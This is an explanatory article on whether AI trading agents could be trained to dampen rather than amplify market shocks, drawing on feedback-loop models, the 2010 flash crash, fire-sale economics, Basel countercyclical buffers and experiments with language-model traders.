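# Training AI agents to act countercyclically in shared environments

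## How shared environments amplify shocks, and what it means to lean against them

AI agents are software systems that take a goal from a person or firm and choose and carry out actions to achieve it, often without checking back at each step. Many of them act in shared environments, such as stock exchanges, data networks and fisheries, where one participant's actions change the conditions for the rest. A small disturbance can grow large there because participants react to it and then to each other's reactions. Countercyclical agents would shrink the disturbance by acting against the collective movement instead of joining it.

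Central banks are discussing whether anyone can build trading agents of this kind. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked in *Agents of change* whether agents' objective functions "could incorporate public policy objectives". She was speaking at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026. An objective function is the quantity that developers build a system to maximise, which for a trading agent would normally be one client's profit, with some allowance for risk. Breeden was asking whether it could also include a goal that no single client requested, such as an orderly market.

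When an agent sells an asset and the price drops, other holders lose money too. Their loss is an externality, a cost or benefit to others that the actor does not take into account. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's actions and makes high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is based only on profit for the principal (the person or firm the agent acts for), training does not account for other people's losses. The agent can therefore serve its principal faithfully and still worsen a market-wide fall in prices.

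Procyclical behaviour follows the collective movement and so enlarges it. When bonds fall in price, a hedge fund that borrowed to buy them has more debt relative to its assets, so it sells some bonds to restore the ratio. The selling lowers the price further, for this fund and for any other with the same position. An investor with spare cash who buys those bonds is acting countercyclically. In a data network, a program that responds to lost data by sending more copies adds to the congestion that caused the loss. Slowing down relieves it. A fishery is an example of a common pool, a resource that many can draw on and that overuse can exhaust. If fish grow scarce and each boat races to catch what is left before the others do, the stock falls faster. A boat that cuts its catch gives the stock time to recover, but it gives up income that its rivals may collect.

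The bond example is current. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited market intelligence that hedge funds cutting their borrowed positions had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. Spillovers to other markets were limited. Many of these funds pursue similar strategies across several countries, which is enough to amplify shocks whether or not they use AI.

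### How far agents trade on their own

Breeden said that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden added that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* had raised a similar concern, describing how AI-based strategies might lead firms into correlated positions. By April 2026, the Bank had told Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, that it was running scenario analysis and simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the tests would focus on herding, which means following others while disregarding one's own information.

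Breeden's statement about present use rests on a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body whose members include banks and investment firms. Practitioners from those firms wrote the review. According to FMSB, firms embed market-facing AI in their existing trading systems under human supervision, and fully autonomous trading systems are not yet present in financial markets. This is useful evidence about large firms, but the review was already four months old when Breeden spoke. And as Lambert (2026) noted in *AI in Markets* when the review was published in February, it did not cover direct trading with generative AI, the technology behind most of today's agents.

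Reporting from late 2026 still supports Breeden on professional trading. In November, institutional traders said agentic traders were "a long way off" and expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026), the deputy chief investment officer of Acadian, an asset manager, described AI-driven execution working with human oversight.

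Retail trading has moved faster. At the end of September the brokerage Robinhood began offering agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, who can give them orders in plain English. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version, and that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day for each account, which seems too many to all be completed trades. *睡着觉也能炒股* (卜), a Chinese report on the launch, describes the 30 million as operations, a word that could also cover steps such as looking up a price.

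Not all of these agents act without human approval. According to 卜, Robinhood has them ask for approval of every trade unless the customer changes the setting, and it confines them to a separate account. Still, a customer can instruct an agent to check the market each morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or to run a strategy overnight. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans handing their stock portfolios to agents in a similar way. So Breeden's description fits the trading firms it was about, but it no longer covers everyone who trades.

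The 150,000 accounts are about half a percent of Robinhood's customers, and there is no sign that their agents have moved a market so far. Roberts raises the possibility of agents one day rushing into or out of an asset together. This is a little easier to imagine because customers at launch choose among only three models from two companies, and one is free until the end of the year.

### How many damping agents are enough

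A small model shows what it would take to stop such a rush. Suppose that every price move causes, through everyone's reactions, a further move g times as large. The number g is the loop gain. A shock that moves the price by 1 leads to a second move of g, a third of g × g, and so on. If g lies between 0 and 1 the moves shrink, and together they come to

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

With g at 0.5, the price moves twice as far in total as the original shock, and with g at 0.9, ten times as far. If g is 1 or more, each move is at least as large as the one before, so the total is not finite. The price keeps moving until something outside the model stops it, perhaps buyers looking for bargains or an exchange halting trading.

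Now put two kinds of agent in the market. Amplifying agents react with +1.2, so that if all agents were of this kind a fall of one dollar would lead to a further fall of $1.20. Damping agents react with −0.5: left to themselves, they would answer a one-dollar fall with enough buying to lift the price by 50 cents. If s is the share of damping agents, the loop gain is the weighted average of the two reactions:

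g = 1.2 × (1 − s) − 0.5 × s = 1.2 − 1.7s.

The runaway stops when g drops below 1, which happens once s exceeds 0.2/1.7, or about 12%. These values are illustrative and are not based on market data.

| Share of damping agents | Loop gain g | Total move after a shock of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | no limit |
| 10% | 1.03 | no limit |
| 12% | 0.996 | 250 |
| 15% | 0.945 | about 18 |
| 20% | 0.86 | about 7.1 |
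| 30% | 0.69 | about 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.35 | about 1.5 |

A minority of damping agents is enough to keep the total price move finite. At 12%, however, the market still multiplies each shock by 250, so it is stable only in a mathematical sense. Most of the practical benefit comes just above the threshold. Raising the share of damping agents from 12% to 20% cuts the total move from 250 times the shock to about 7, while raising it from 20% to 50% only cuts it from 7 to 1.5. At about 71%, the agents' reactions cancel out and the market passes on the shock at its original size. Above that, damping agents begin to push prices back, and if they react strongly enough, they can overcorrect and start swings of their own.

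If the second group does nothing when prices move, so that its reaction is 0 instead of −0.5, the share needed to prevent a runaway rises from about 12% to about 17%. Agents can therefore do much to prevent a runaway just by not joining in, which is presumably easier to ask of them than buying into a falling market. Active damping is more useful above the threshold. When the second group makes up 20% of agents, the total move is 25 if they do nothing and 7.1 if they lean the other way. The threshold also depends heavily on how strongly the other agents react. If amplifying agents reacted with +2 instead of +1.2, the necessary share of damping agents would be 40%.

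The share s measures trading weight, not headcount, so a thousand small retail agents may count for less than one large fund. For simplicity, the model also lets damping agents keep reacting with −0.5 no matter how much they have already bought, whereas real buyers run out of money or of willingness to take risk.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of buyers reaching that limit occurred in the market for the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the joint report of the two US market regulators at length and add their own analysis of every trade in the contract over four days. The automated programs involved were simpler than modern AI, and many were very fast.

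The main share indices were already down more than 4% from the day before, according to the regulators' summary as TraderPlanet reproduced it, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The press widely named the seller as Waddell & Reed, though the official report named no firm, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted. Waddell said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

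The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A falling price therefore did not slow its selling, and heavier trading sped it up.

At first other traders bought what the fund was selling. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Then, between 2:41 and 2:44, they aggressively sold about 2,000 of them, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which draws on the official report. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the extra trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves because too few longer-term buyers wanted them. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi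 and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the academic study, calls this a "hot potato" effect.

A rough calculation shows the size of the volume rule's own loop gain. Suppose that each contract the program sold changed hands k times within the minute. Those trades would add k contracts to the volume, and the program would sell 0.09k more in the next minute. The selling would sustain itself entirely if k were about 11, but a much smaller k could still do harm. At k = 5, the gain is 0.45, and each contract sold eventually leads to about 0.8 further sales.

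By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), in testimony to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange, CME, said the last drop of 12.75 points, a little over 1% of the index, took roughly half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts by several participants.

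That fall set off an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic, which paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market then reopened with an auction, the same procedure it uses every morning. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

In the model's terms, the pause broke the feedback loop between trades and prices for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. The order of events fits that explanation, but a single afternoon is not enough to separate the effect of the pause from that of buyers who happened to arrive. The recovery was uneven. Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades, many of them for retail customers, went through at prices at least 60% away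 from those of 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back near their levels before the drop.

Kirilenko and colleagues' data show that the market had little capacity to damp the shock. Over all four days, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, and the slower intermediaries, whom the study calls Market Makers, never held more than 1,500. Together the two groups held fewer than 6,000, while the order was to sell 75,000. Nobody in this market had a formal duty to keep buying. A third group absorbed most of the gap between what long-term sellers sold and what long-term buyers bought. It could take on more because it was probably selling shares elsewhere at the same time, which carried the pressure into the stock market.

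The two groups of intermediaries also traded differently from second to second. Market Makers tended to buy as the price fell and sell as it rose, which is countercyclical, and they kept what they had bought until after the pause. But the statistical link between their buying and the price changed during the crash. High-frequency traders tended to buy in the same seconds in which the price rose and sell in those in which it fell. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from this, since trades and prices determine each other. But high-frequency traders had shown the same pattern on the three ordinary days before the crash, and it did not change when prices collapsed.

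## Why individually sensible choices leave a system fragile

The fast traders and Market Makers of May 2010 could absorb only a small part of what the mutual fund was selling. Each firm had good reason to cap its holdings, because a trader who keeps buying in a falling market can go bankrupt. Economists have studied how such caps, though sensible for each firm, can leave a market without buyers just when sellers need them. Their work underlies macroprudential policy, regulation aimed at the stability of the whole financial system rather than the soundness of single firms.

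### From losses to forced sales

Most professional traders borrow part of the money for their positions. A hedge fund that buys a bond for $100 might borrow $90 against it and put up the other $10, which traders call the margin or haircut. The margins on all its positions cannot exceed its capital. Brunnermeier and Pedersen built a model around this limit in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*. In their model, customers need to sell, speculators buy from them and wait for a better price, and financiers lend to the speculators. The speculators trade countercyclically as long as they have capital to spare.

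A fire sale starts when speculators lose money, perhaps on something unrelated. Their remaining capital no longer covers the margins on everything they hold, so they have to sell, or at least buy less from customers. The price drops below what the asset is worth, which causes losses on whatever the speculators still hold, and those losses force more sales. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this the loss spiral. Meanwhile, a margin spiral develops as financiers see prices swinging and raise margins to protect themselves. The same capital then supports a smaller position, so the speculators have to sell again.

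The margin spiral depends on what financiers know. If they could tell that a price had fallen only because some customers were in a hurry to sell, they would lower the margin, since the price would probably rebound. Financiers who see only prices may mistake the fall for a response to bad news and raise the margin.

The model also gives the size of the effect. Suppose that speculators lose one dollar of capital while customers are trying to sell. Let k be the capital that a one-dollar fall in the price frees: customers offer less at a lower price, so speculators have a smaller position to fund. Let l be the capital that the same fall uses up through losses on earlier holdings and through higher margins. As long as k is larger than l, the price has to fall by

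1/(k − l) = 1/k + l/k² + l²/k³ + …

Each term after 1/k represents one more pass through the spirals, and l/k is the loop gain from the earlier model. The two spirals strengthen each other. When k is 1, a loss spiral that offsets 0.4 of k makes the price fall by 1.67 instead of 1, and a margin spiral that offsets 0.3 makes it fall by 1.43. With both spirals, the price falls by 3.33, and the extra fall of 2.33 is about twice what the two would add separately.

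Prices can also fall suddenly. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, bad news has cut a share's value from 130 to 120, and customers want to sell 30 shares. The speculators start with no shares and 900 in capital. At a price of 120, the margin is about 30 per share, so buying all 30 shares takes roughly all their capital. The market can settle at 120 or at about 94, where bigger price swings have raised margins and speculators can afford fewer shares. If the speculators then lose 150 of their capital, the market can settle only at a much lower price than 120, although nothing about the share itself has changed.

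Parts of this sequence have occurred in real crises. In the crash of October 1987, the margin on a futures contract on US shares rose from $5,000 to $15,000. By the close on 19 October, thirteen of the New York Stock Exchange's specialist units, the firms that kept trading going in particular shares, had no buying power left. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had planned for such a spiral. It had estimated how far haircuts would rise under stress and had negotiated margins fixed for several weeks on many of its loans. Other firms with similar strategies had not done so, and in September 1998 fourteen banks took the fund over because it could no longer finance its positions.

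*Financial stability and growth* (Hall, 2025), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes a more recent case. In 2022, yields on long-dated British government bonds rose by 1.3 percentage points within days, three times any comparable earlier move. Pension schemes held these bonds through funds that used borrowed money and had prepared for a rise of 1 point. The funds sold bonds in waves, which threatened to push yields up further, until the Bank intervened by buying bonds over 13 days. According to Hall, the pension schemes were becoming more solvent as yields rose, but they were short of cash, which was enough to start the selling.

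### What each borrower leaves out

Speculators in the model know that spirals happen, so they keep some capital in reserve. The reserve is still too small for the group, because part of its benefit goes to other people.

Jeanne and Korinek (2009), in *Managing Credit Booms and Busts*, isolated that part by comparing a borrower with an imaginary planner. The planner faces the same borrowing limits but chooses everyone's debt at once. A borrower can owe at most ψ + φp, where p is the price of an asset that serves as collateral, φ is the amount by which the limit moves when that price moves by a dollar, and ψ is a fixed sum. In good times, when the limit does not bind today, the two choose debt so that

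borrower: u′(c₀) = βR × E[u′(c₁)]

planner: u′(c₀) = βR × E[u′(c₁) + λ₁ × φ × p′(m₁)]

The left side is the value of spending one more dollar now. The right side is the expected loss from having one dollar less next period, adjusted for interest (R) and impatience (β). In a bust, u′(c₁) is high because borrowers who hit their limit must cut spending. So each borrower already accounts for the danger of a bust, but only as far as it affects their own spending.

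The planner's extra term is the effect on everyone's borrowing limit. If borrowers as a group enter a bust with m₁ (their income and savings minus their debts) one dollar lower, they have to sell, or try to sell, more of the asset, and its price falls by p′(m₁). Every borrower's limit then falls by φ times that amount. The last factor, λ₁, is the value of an extra dollar of borrowing room, which is zero unless the limit binds. One borrower among thousands barely moves the price and can reasonably treat it as given, but that small change tightens every borrower's limit at once, and the combined effect is not small. As Hall put it, firms "never factor in externalities" of this kind unless someone forces them to.

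Jeanne and Korinek fitted the model to small and medium-sized US businesses, with a bust about once in twenty years. The planner's choice reduced the fall in asset prices during a bust from 12.3% to 10.3%, and the fall in spending from 6.2% to 5.2%, a modest improvement of about a sixth. A tax on borrowing that rose to 0.56% of debt in a boom and dropped to zero in a bust was enough to achieve this. The result may not be a good guide to heavily indebted traders, though. For the small businesses, φ was only 0.046, so a one-dollar fall in asset values cut the borrowing limit by less than 5 cents. For financial firms that put up margins of a few percent, φ is close to 1, and the model then has several possible outcomes, including crashes that happen because everyone expects them.

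*Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions* (Dávila and Korinek, 2016) examines how general the argument is. It finds that the effect of prices on borrowing limits generally leads to too much borrowing, provided that asset prices rise with borrowers' wealth. A falling price also moves money from sellers to buyers, and that effect can make borrowing either too high or too low. Fire sales are neither necessary nor sufficient for inefficiency. If traders can insure against every outcome in advance and their borrowing limits do not depend on prices, a fire sale of any size can be efficient, meaning that a planner with the same constraints could not improve on it.

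Guido Lorenzoni's *Inefficient Credit Booms* (2008) explains what happens when that insurance is missing. In Caballero's restatement (*Credit Booms*, MIT lecture slides, spring 2026), firms borrow to invest and must sell equipment if business turns bad. The buyers use it less productively, so the economy loses output. If all firms borrow a little less at the start, the equipment later sells for a higher price, which gives them some of the insurance they could not buy. But for other parameter values, limiting the early investment is wasteful, which Caballero calls a warning for macroprudential policies. A stabilising agent that resisted every fall in prices would therefore sometimes do harm.

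### A hundred funds

An example with invented numbers shows why explaining all this to the borrowers is not enough. A hundred identical funds each hold assets worth $100 and owe $80, and lenders allow debt of up to 80% of the assets' current value. If the price falls by 1%, each fund's assets are worth $99, its limit is $79.20, and its debt is 80 cents too high. Selling a dollar of assets pays off a dollar of debt but also lowers the limit by 80 cents, so the fund has to sell $4 to comply. Suppose each dollar the average fund sells lowers the price by another 0.15%. The $4 of sales then lower it by 0.6%, which forces each fund to sell a further $2.40, and so on. In the end, the price has fallen by 2.5% in total and each fund has sold $10.

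Suppose each fund chooses before the shock whether to owe $80 or $79. The extra dollar of debt earns 4 cents a year. The shock comes in one year out of twenty, and each dollar of forced sales costs the fund 10 cents in lost future income, because the assets go to buyers who earn less from them.

| Other 99 funds owe | This fund owes | Price fall after the shock | This fund's forced sales | Expected cost per year | Net result per year |
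|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $80 | 2.5% | $10 | 5¢ | −1¢ |
| $80 | $79 | about 2.5% | $5 | 2.5¢ | −2.5¢ |
| $79 | $80 | about 1% | $4 | 2¢ | +2¢ |
| $79 | $79 | 1% | none | 0¢ | 0¢ |

Each fund is better off owing $80, whatever the other funds do. They all choose $80 and lose a cent a year, although they would break even if they all owed $79. A manager who understood the whole mechanism would still choose $80, and so would a software agent that served its fund faithfully. If the extra dollar earned more than 5 cents, the conflict would disappear, because high debt with an occasional fire sale would be better for the group too.

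### A buffer that rises in booms

Regulators have tried to correct this for banks with the countercyclical capital buffer, part of the Basel III standards that followed the crisis of 2007–09. A bank's capital is money from its shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. The buffer is extra capital above the other requirements, and national authorities raise and lower it for the whole banking system.

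The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) tied the buffer to the credit-to-GDP gap. To calculate it, an authority takes total lending to households and firms as a percentage of GDP and subtracts the long-run trend of that percentage. Below a gap of 2 percentage points there is no buffer. From there it rises in a straight line to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points, where it stays. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more.) Between the two thresholds,

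buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8.

A gap of 6 points gives 1.25%, so a bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need €2.5 billion of additional capital.

The buffer matters most when authorities remove it. For example, a bank might have risk-weighted assets of 100 and exactly the capital it needs, 10 for its other requirements and 2 for the buffer. If it loses 1.5, it has 10.5 left, and without new capital it would have to shrink its risk-weighted assets to 87.5 to get back to 12%. If many banks did this at once, they would deepen the slump that caused the losses. If the authority cuts the buffer to zero, the bank needs only 10 and can keep lending.

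The Basel Committee's current guidelines, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), confirm that this is the main purpose and describe restraining the boom as only a "positive side benefit". Authorities deliberately announce buffer increases up to 12 months ahead but let cuts take effect immediately. In the terms of the earlier model, releasing the buffer makes it easier for banks not to join the retreat, but it does not require them to lend more.

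### How the buffer has performed

Hall notes that the UK authorities cut the buffer under stress in 2016 and again in 2020. The pandemic was the first downturn in which authorities used it widely. Many countries released it within a short time, so the administrative process for releasing it works. It is harder to say how much lending this preserved, because governments and central banks were supporting borrowers and markets at the same time.

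The gap had been a poor guide to how large a buffer banks would need. In 2019 it was below the 2-point threshold in all but two euro area countries (ECB, 2019). If authorities had followed the formula mechanically, banks in most of the euro area would have entered the pandemic with no countercyclical buffer to release. Many did not. *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund) found that authorities across Europe based their buffer decisions on neither the gap nor the variables that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends.

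The formula can even wrongly raise the buffer during a recession. Suppose credit is 150% of GDP and the gap is 2 points, so the buffer is zero. If GDP then shrinks by 4% while lending stays the same, the ratio rises to about 156%. With an unchanged trend, the gap is now just over 8 points, and the formula gives a buffer of almost 2%. The Basel Committee warns authorities against following the gap in such cases. It also acknowledges that the trend captures turning points badly and that credit growth can lag behind stress, which makes the gap a poor signal for when to release the buffer.

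*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a set of questions and answers defending the gap, accepts many of the criticisms but reports that the gap has been a robust single indicator of building vulnerabilities across many countries and crises. This is compatible with the failures above, because an indicator can be useful for spotting a credit boom over several years even if it can't predict a virus or identify the week in which banks need relief. The committee now treats the gap as a starting point that authorities weigh against asset prices, funding costs and other evidence.

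Banks have also been reluctant to use their buffers. They may cut lending to stay above a regulatory threshold even where the rules let them go below it, which defeats the purpose of the buffer. The Basel Committee thinks banks may be more willing to use their buffers once an authority has explicitly lowered the requirement. It also recommends that the authority announce how long the reduction should last, so that banks don't fear having to rebuild the buffer within months.

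These problems have led authorities towards a positive neutral rate, a buffer above zero even when credit growth is normal. The committee permits this but does not require it. Banks then have a buffer to use after any sudden shock, whether or not a credit boom came before it. A neutral rate also makes the rule less dependent on the gap, since authorities no longer have to detect a boom in time to have any buffer. However, banks must hold more capital in ordinary years. Hall describes the extreme as the "stability of the graveyard", in which firms insure themselves against everything and financial services become too expensive to provide. The Bank therefore accepts that very large shocks will overwhelm private reserves, and keeps its own tools for them.

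### What an individual agent lacks

A countercyclical rule has to respond to the state of the whole system, which a trading agent usually cannot observe. The agent sees prices, trading volumes and its principal's account, but not how much other traders have borrowed or how close they are to their limits, and those determine whether a fall in prices will cause further falls. It is in much the same position as the financiers in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, who raise margins because they cannot distinguish forced selling from bad news. Even regulators, who can demand figures from every bank, struggle to interpret them.

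An agent could easily build a reserve in good times by holding cash or borrowing less, but it has no reason to. The reserve lowers its principal's returns while markets stay calm, and the principal can respond by changing the instruction or switching to another agent. The fund that cut its debt to $79 when no other fund did was in this situation.

Software can start buying the moment a condition holds, which seems to make releasing a reserve easier for an agent than for a bank, but the reserve has to be available at that moment. A broker may raise margins while prices are falling, or a frightened principal may withdraw the money. An authority can publicly tell every bank at once that it may now use its capital, but agents get no such announcement, so an agent acting on its own judgement cannot know whether others will buy too.

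Finally, agents lack an obligation that also covers their competitors, so if one agent restrains itself in a boom, its rivals can take the trades it declines. A bank, by contrast, has to meet the buffer whether or not it agrees with the authority's view of the credit cycle. The Basel Committee's rules also apply a country's buffer, up to 2.5%, to internationally active foreign banks that lend there, because they could otherwise take over the lending that domestic banks give up.

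## Whether AI agents amplify shocks when nobody trains them not to

An agent with no obligation to restrain itself can still dampen a shock, for example by buying whatever looks cheap as prices fall. But many agents might read the same data in the same way and all sell at once. An agent trained to make a profit might also learn that it earns more when prices are unstable. Researchers have tested several forms of the first danger, using language models and simpler learning programs. Support for the second comes mostly from theory and a few simulations.

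### Language models in a herding experiment

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models in an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 professionals from financial firms in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight participants trade one unit each, in random order, with a computerised market maker that sets the price. Each participant sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal that is correct 70% of the time, white for 100 and blue for 0.

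Participants say in advance what they would do with either colour, which shows whether they use the signal. Someone who would buy on both white and blue is ignoring it, which counts as herding if most earlier trades were purchases and as contrarian behaviour if most were sales.

In one treatment, the price reflects all the information in earlier trades. After one purchase it is 70, and after two it is about 84. A trader who then gets a blue signal should value the asset at 70 and sell, while a trader with a white signal should value it at about 93 and buy. The signal always determines whether a trader should buy or sell, so ignoring it is never profitable. In another treatment, the market maker assumes that most trades are random, so the price barely moves from 50. After a few purchases, the asset is worth more than the price even to a trader with a blue signal, so herding becomes profitable.

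The AI figures below are averages over four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. For the last column, the agents' prompt also specified when herding was the best choice.

| Decision | Humans, price reacts fully | AI, price reacts fully | Humans, price reacts weakly | AI, price reacts weakly | AI with advice, price reacts weakly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys on white, sells on blue | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% | 19% |
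| Follows one colour, does not trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Makes the same trade on both colours | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| Does not trade on either colour | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

Without advice, the AI agents never herded. They ignored their signal in 9% of decisions, and all of those decisions were contrarian. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI in investing could lead to fewer bubbles.

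The agents' explanations make this less reassuring. In nearly two thirds of them, the agent valued the asset from its own signal alone, at 70 on white and 30 on blue. (Llama 3 rarely did this.) Such an agent sells on both colours when the price reaches 84 and buys on both when it falls to 16. This behaviour is countercyclical, but it arises because the agent fails to see that other people's trades contain information.

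The same rule can explain the jump from 61% to 97%. When the price stays near 50, an agent that values the asset at 70 or 30 will always buy on white and sell on blue, which Hansen and Lee count as rational. So the agents did not need to reason better in that treatment, because the price never reached a level at which their mistake would have led to a contrarian trade. The mistake still reduced their profits, since herding would have been more profitable in 37% of their decisions.

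This changed when the prompt included advice each round on whether following the herd was optimal. Agents then herded profitably in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experimental currency. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions and Nova Pro in none. Herding also seems to have reinforced itself. It was the best choice in 82% of decisions, up from 37%, presumably because each trade with the herd lengthened the run of trades that the next agent saw.

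Without the advice, describing the agent as a professional trader who maximises profit made little difference. The agents were apparently willing to herd but did not work out when it was profitable. Trading firms have a strong incentive to correct this, and more capable models may work it out by themselves. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the models' tendency not to herd as a lasting trait.

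### A run on a fund

Investors can also amplify a shock without copying anyone. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, studied this in a simulated mutual fund with 50 investors. Thirty of them can redeem their share today for 1 or keep it. To pay out 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, and the loss falls on those who stay. If W investors redeem, each of the others later receives

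2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. If nobody redeems, staying pays 2θ, which beats 1 as long as θ is above 0.5. If the 29 other active investors all redeem, the fraction drops to about 0.65, and staying is better only when θ is above about 0.76. Between those values, it is best to do whatever the others do.

Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor in separate simulations. In one set, all thirty active investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In the other set, all thirty were separate copies of the language model DeepSeek R1, which received the same description of the fund.

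At first, the payoff depended only on θ and on how many investors redeemed. The Q-learners coordinated well, all redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was above. Anand and colleagues then added default risk, so that the fund's investments returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This left the average return unchanged, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave as before. The language models did, but the Q-learners kept redeeming up to a θ of about 0.85, well into the range where staying is better no matter what the others do.

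The Q-learners' updating rule explains why. After each round, the new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest payoff. Suppose that θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so that staying earns 1.6 on average. If the fund then defaults five times in a row, the estimate falls to

1.6 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.94,

which is less than the 1 that redeeming always pays. The chance of five defaults in five rounds is only 1 in 3,125, but training lasted 500,000 rounds, spread over 25 values of θ, so such a streak is likely to occur several times. Afterwards the agent redeems, and therefore stops seeing that staying usually pays. It does occasionally try an action at random, but the probability of this shrinks to below 1% by the end of training. Meanwhile, every redemption lowers the payoff for those who stay, which can drive them out too.

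Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. Slower learning delayed the effect but did not remove it.

The language models instead disagreed with one another when θ was 0.55, where the best choice depends on what the others do. Some agents stayed because they assumed that everyone else would. Others redeemed because they expected a run, gave both outcomes equal odds or prepared for the worst. They disagreed even though their prompts were identical and the setting that controls randomness was at zero, so identical models do not always act identically, at least when a problem has several defensible answers. The fund avoided a complete run in such cases, but nobody could have predicted how many investors would leave.

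The agents behaved consistently again when each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. They all followed the same kind of rule, redeeming if the reading fell below a cutoff, which in theory is about 0.57. If readings are accurate to within 0.01, nobody should redeem at a θ of 0.59 and everybody should at 0.55, and the agents followed this pattern closely. Their behaviour was now predictable, but a small deterioration in the fund could make every active investor leave. Redeeming when θ is between 0.5 and the cutoff is also wasteful, because any fund with a θ above 0.5 is worth more if everyone stays.

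The prompt may have helped the models agree. It described the errors in the readings exactly as a textbook on such games would, and some agents recognised the textbook problem in their reasoning. Investors in a real fund do not know how far off everyone else's information might be.

### When prices have an anchor

A bubble takes longer to develop than a run, which can be over after one decision. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) let language models trade for 30 rounds in a type of market where people often produce bubbles. Each round, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1, averaging 0.7, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, each share converts to 14 units of cash. Since 0.7/0.05 is also 14, a share is worth 14 in every round, which traders can work out from the instructions.

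In most of the markets, 20 copies of a single model traded with one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the root-mean-square gap between the price and 14 to within about 1 unit. The gap was about 4 with Grok-2, about 5 with GPT-3.5, and about 21 for the average price in 19 human markets. Grok-2's markets showed a bubble followed by a crash, while prices in GPT-3.5's markets kept rising. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering.

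Henning and colleagues also ran three markets that mixed all six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, but the third produced a bubble, which peaked lower than bubbles among human traders usually do. Mixing models therefore doesn't guarantee stability, and a market of only the steadiest model did better than the third mixed market. Three markets are too few to show which models caused the bubble.

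There was no obvious value to hold on to in the markets that del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, created with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Six agents forecast the next price in each of 50 rounds, and the more accurate their forecasts, the more they earned. Their forecasts in turn set the price, in one of two ways:

positive feedback: price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + noise

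negative feedback: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + noise

Positive feedback resembles a stock market, where people who expect higher prices buy, which raises prices. Negative feedback resembles farming, where growers who expect a high price plant more, which lowers the price. In both versions, if everyone forecast 60, the price would be about 60, but the agents had to discover this.

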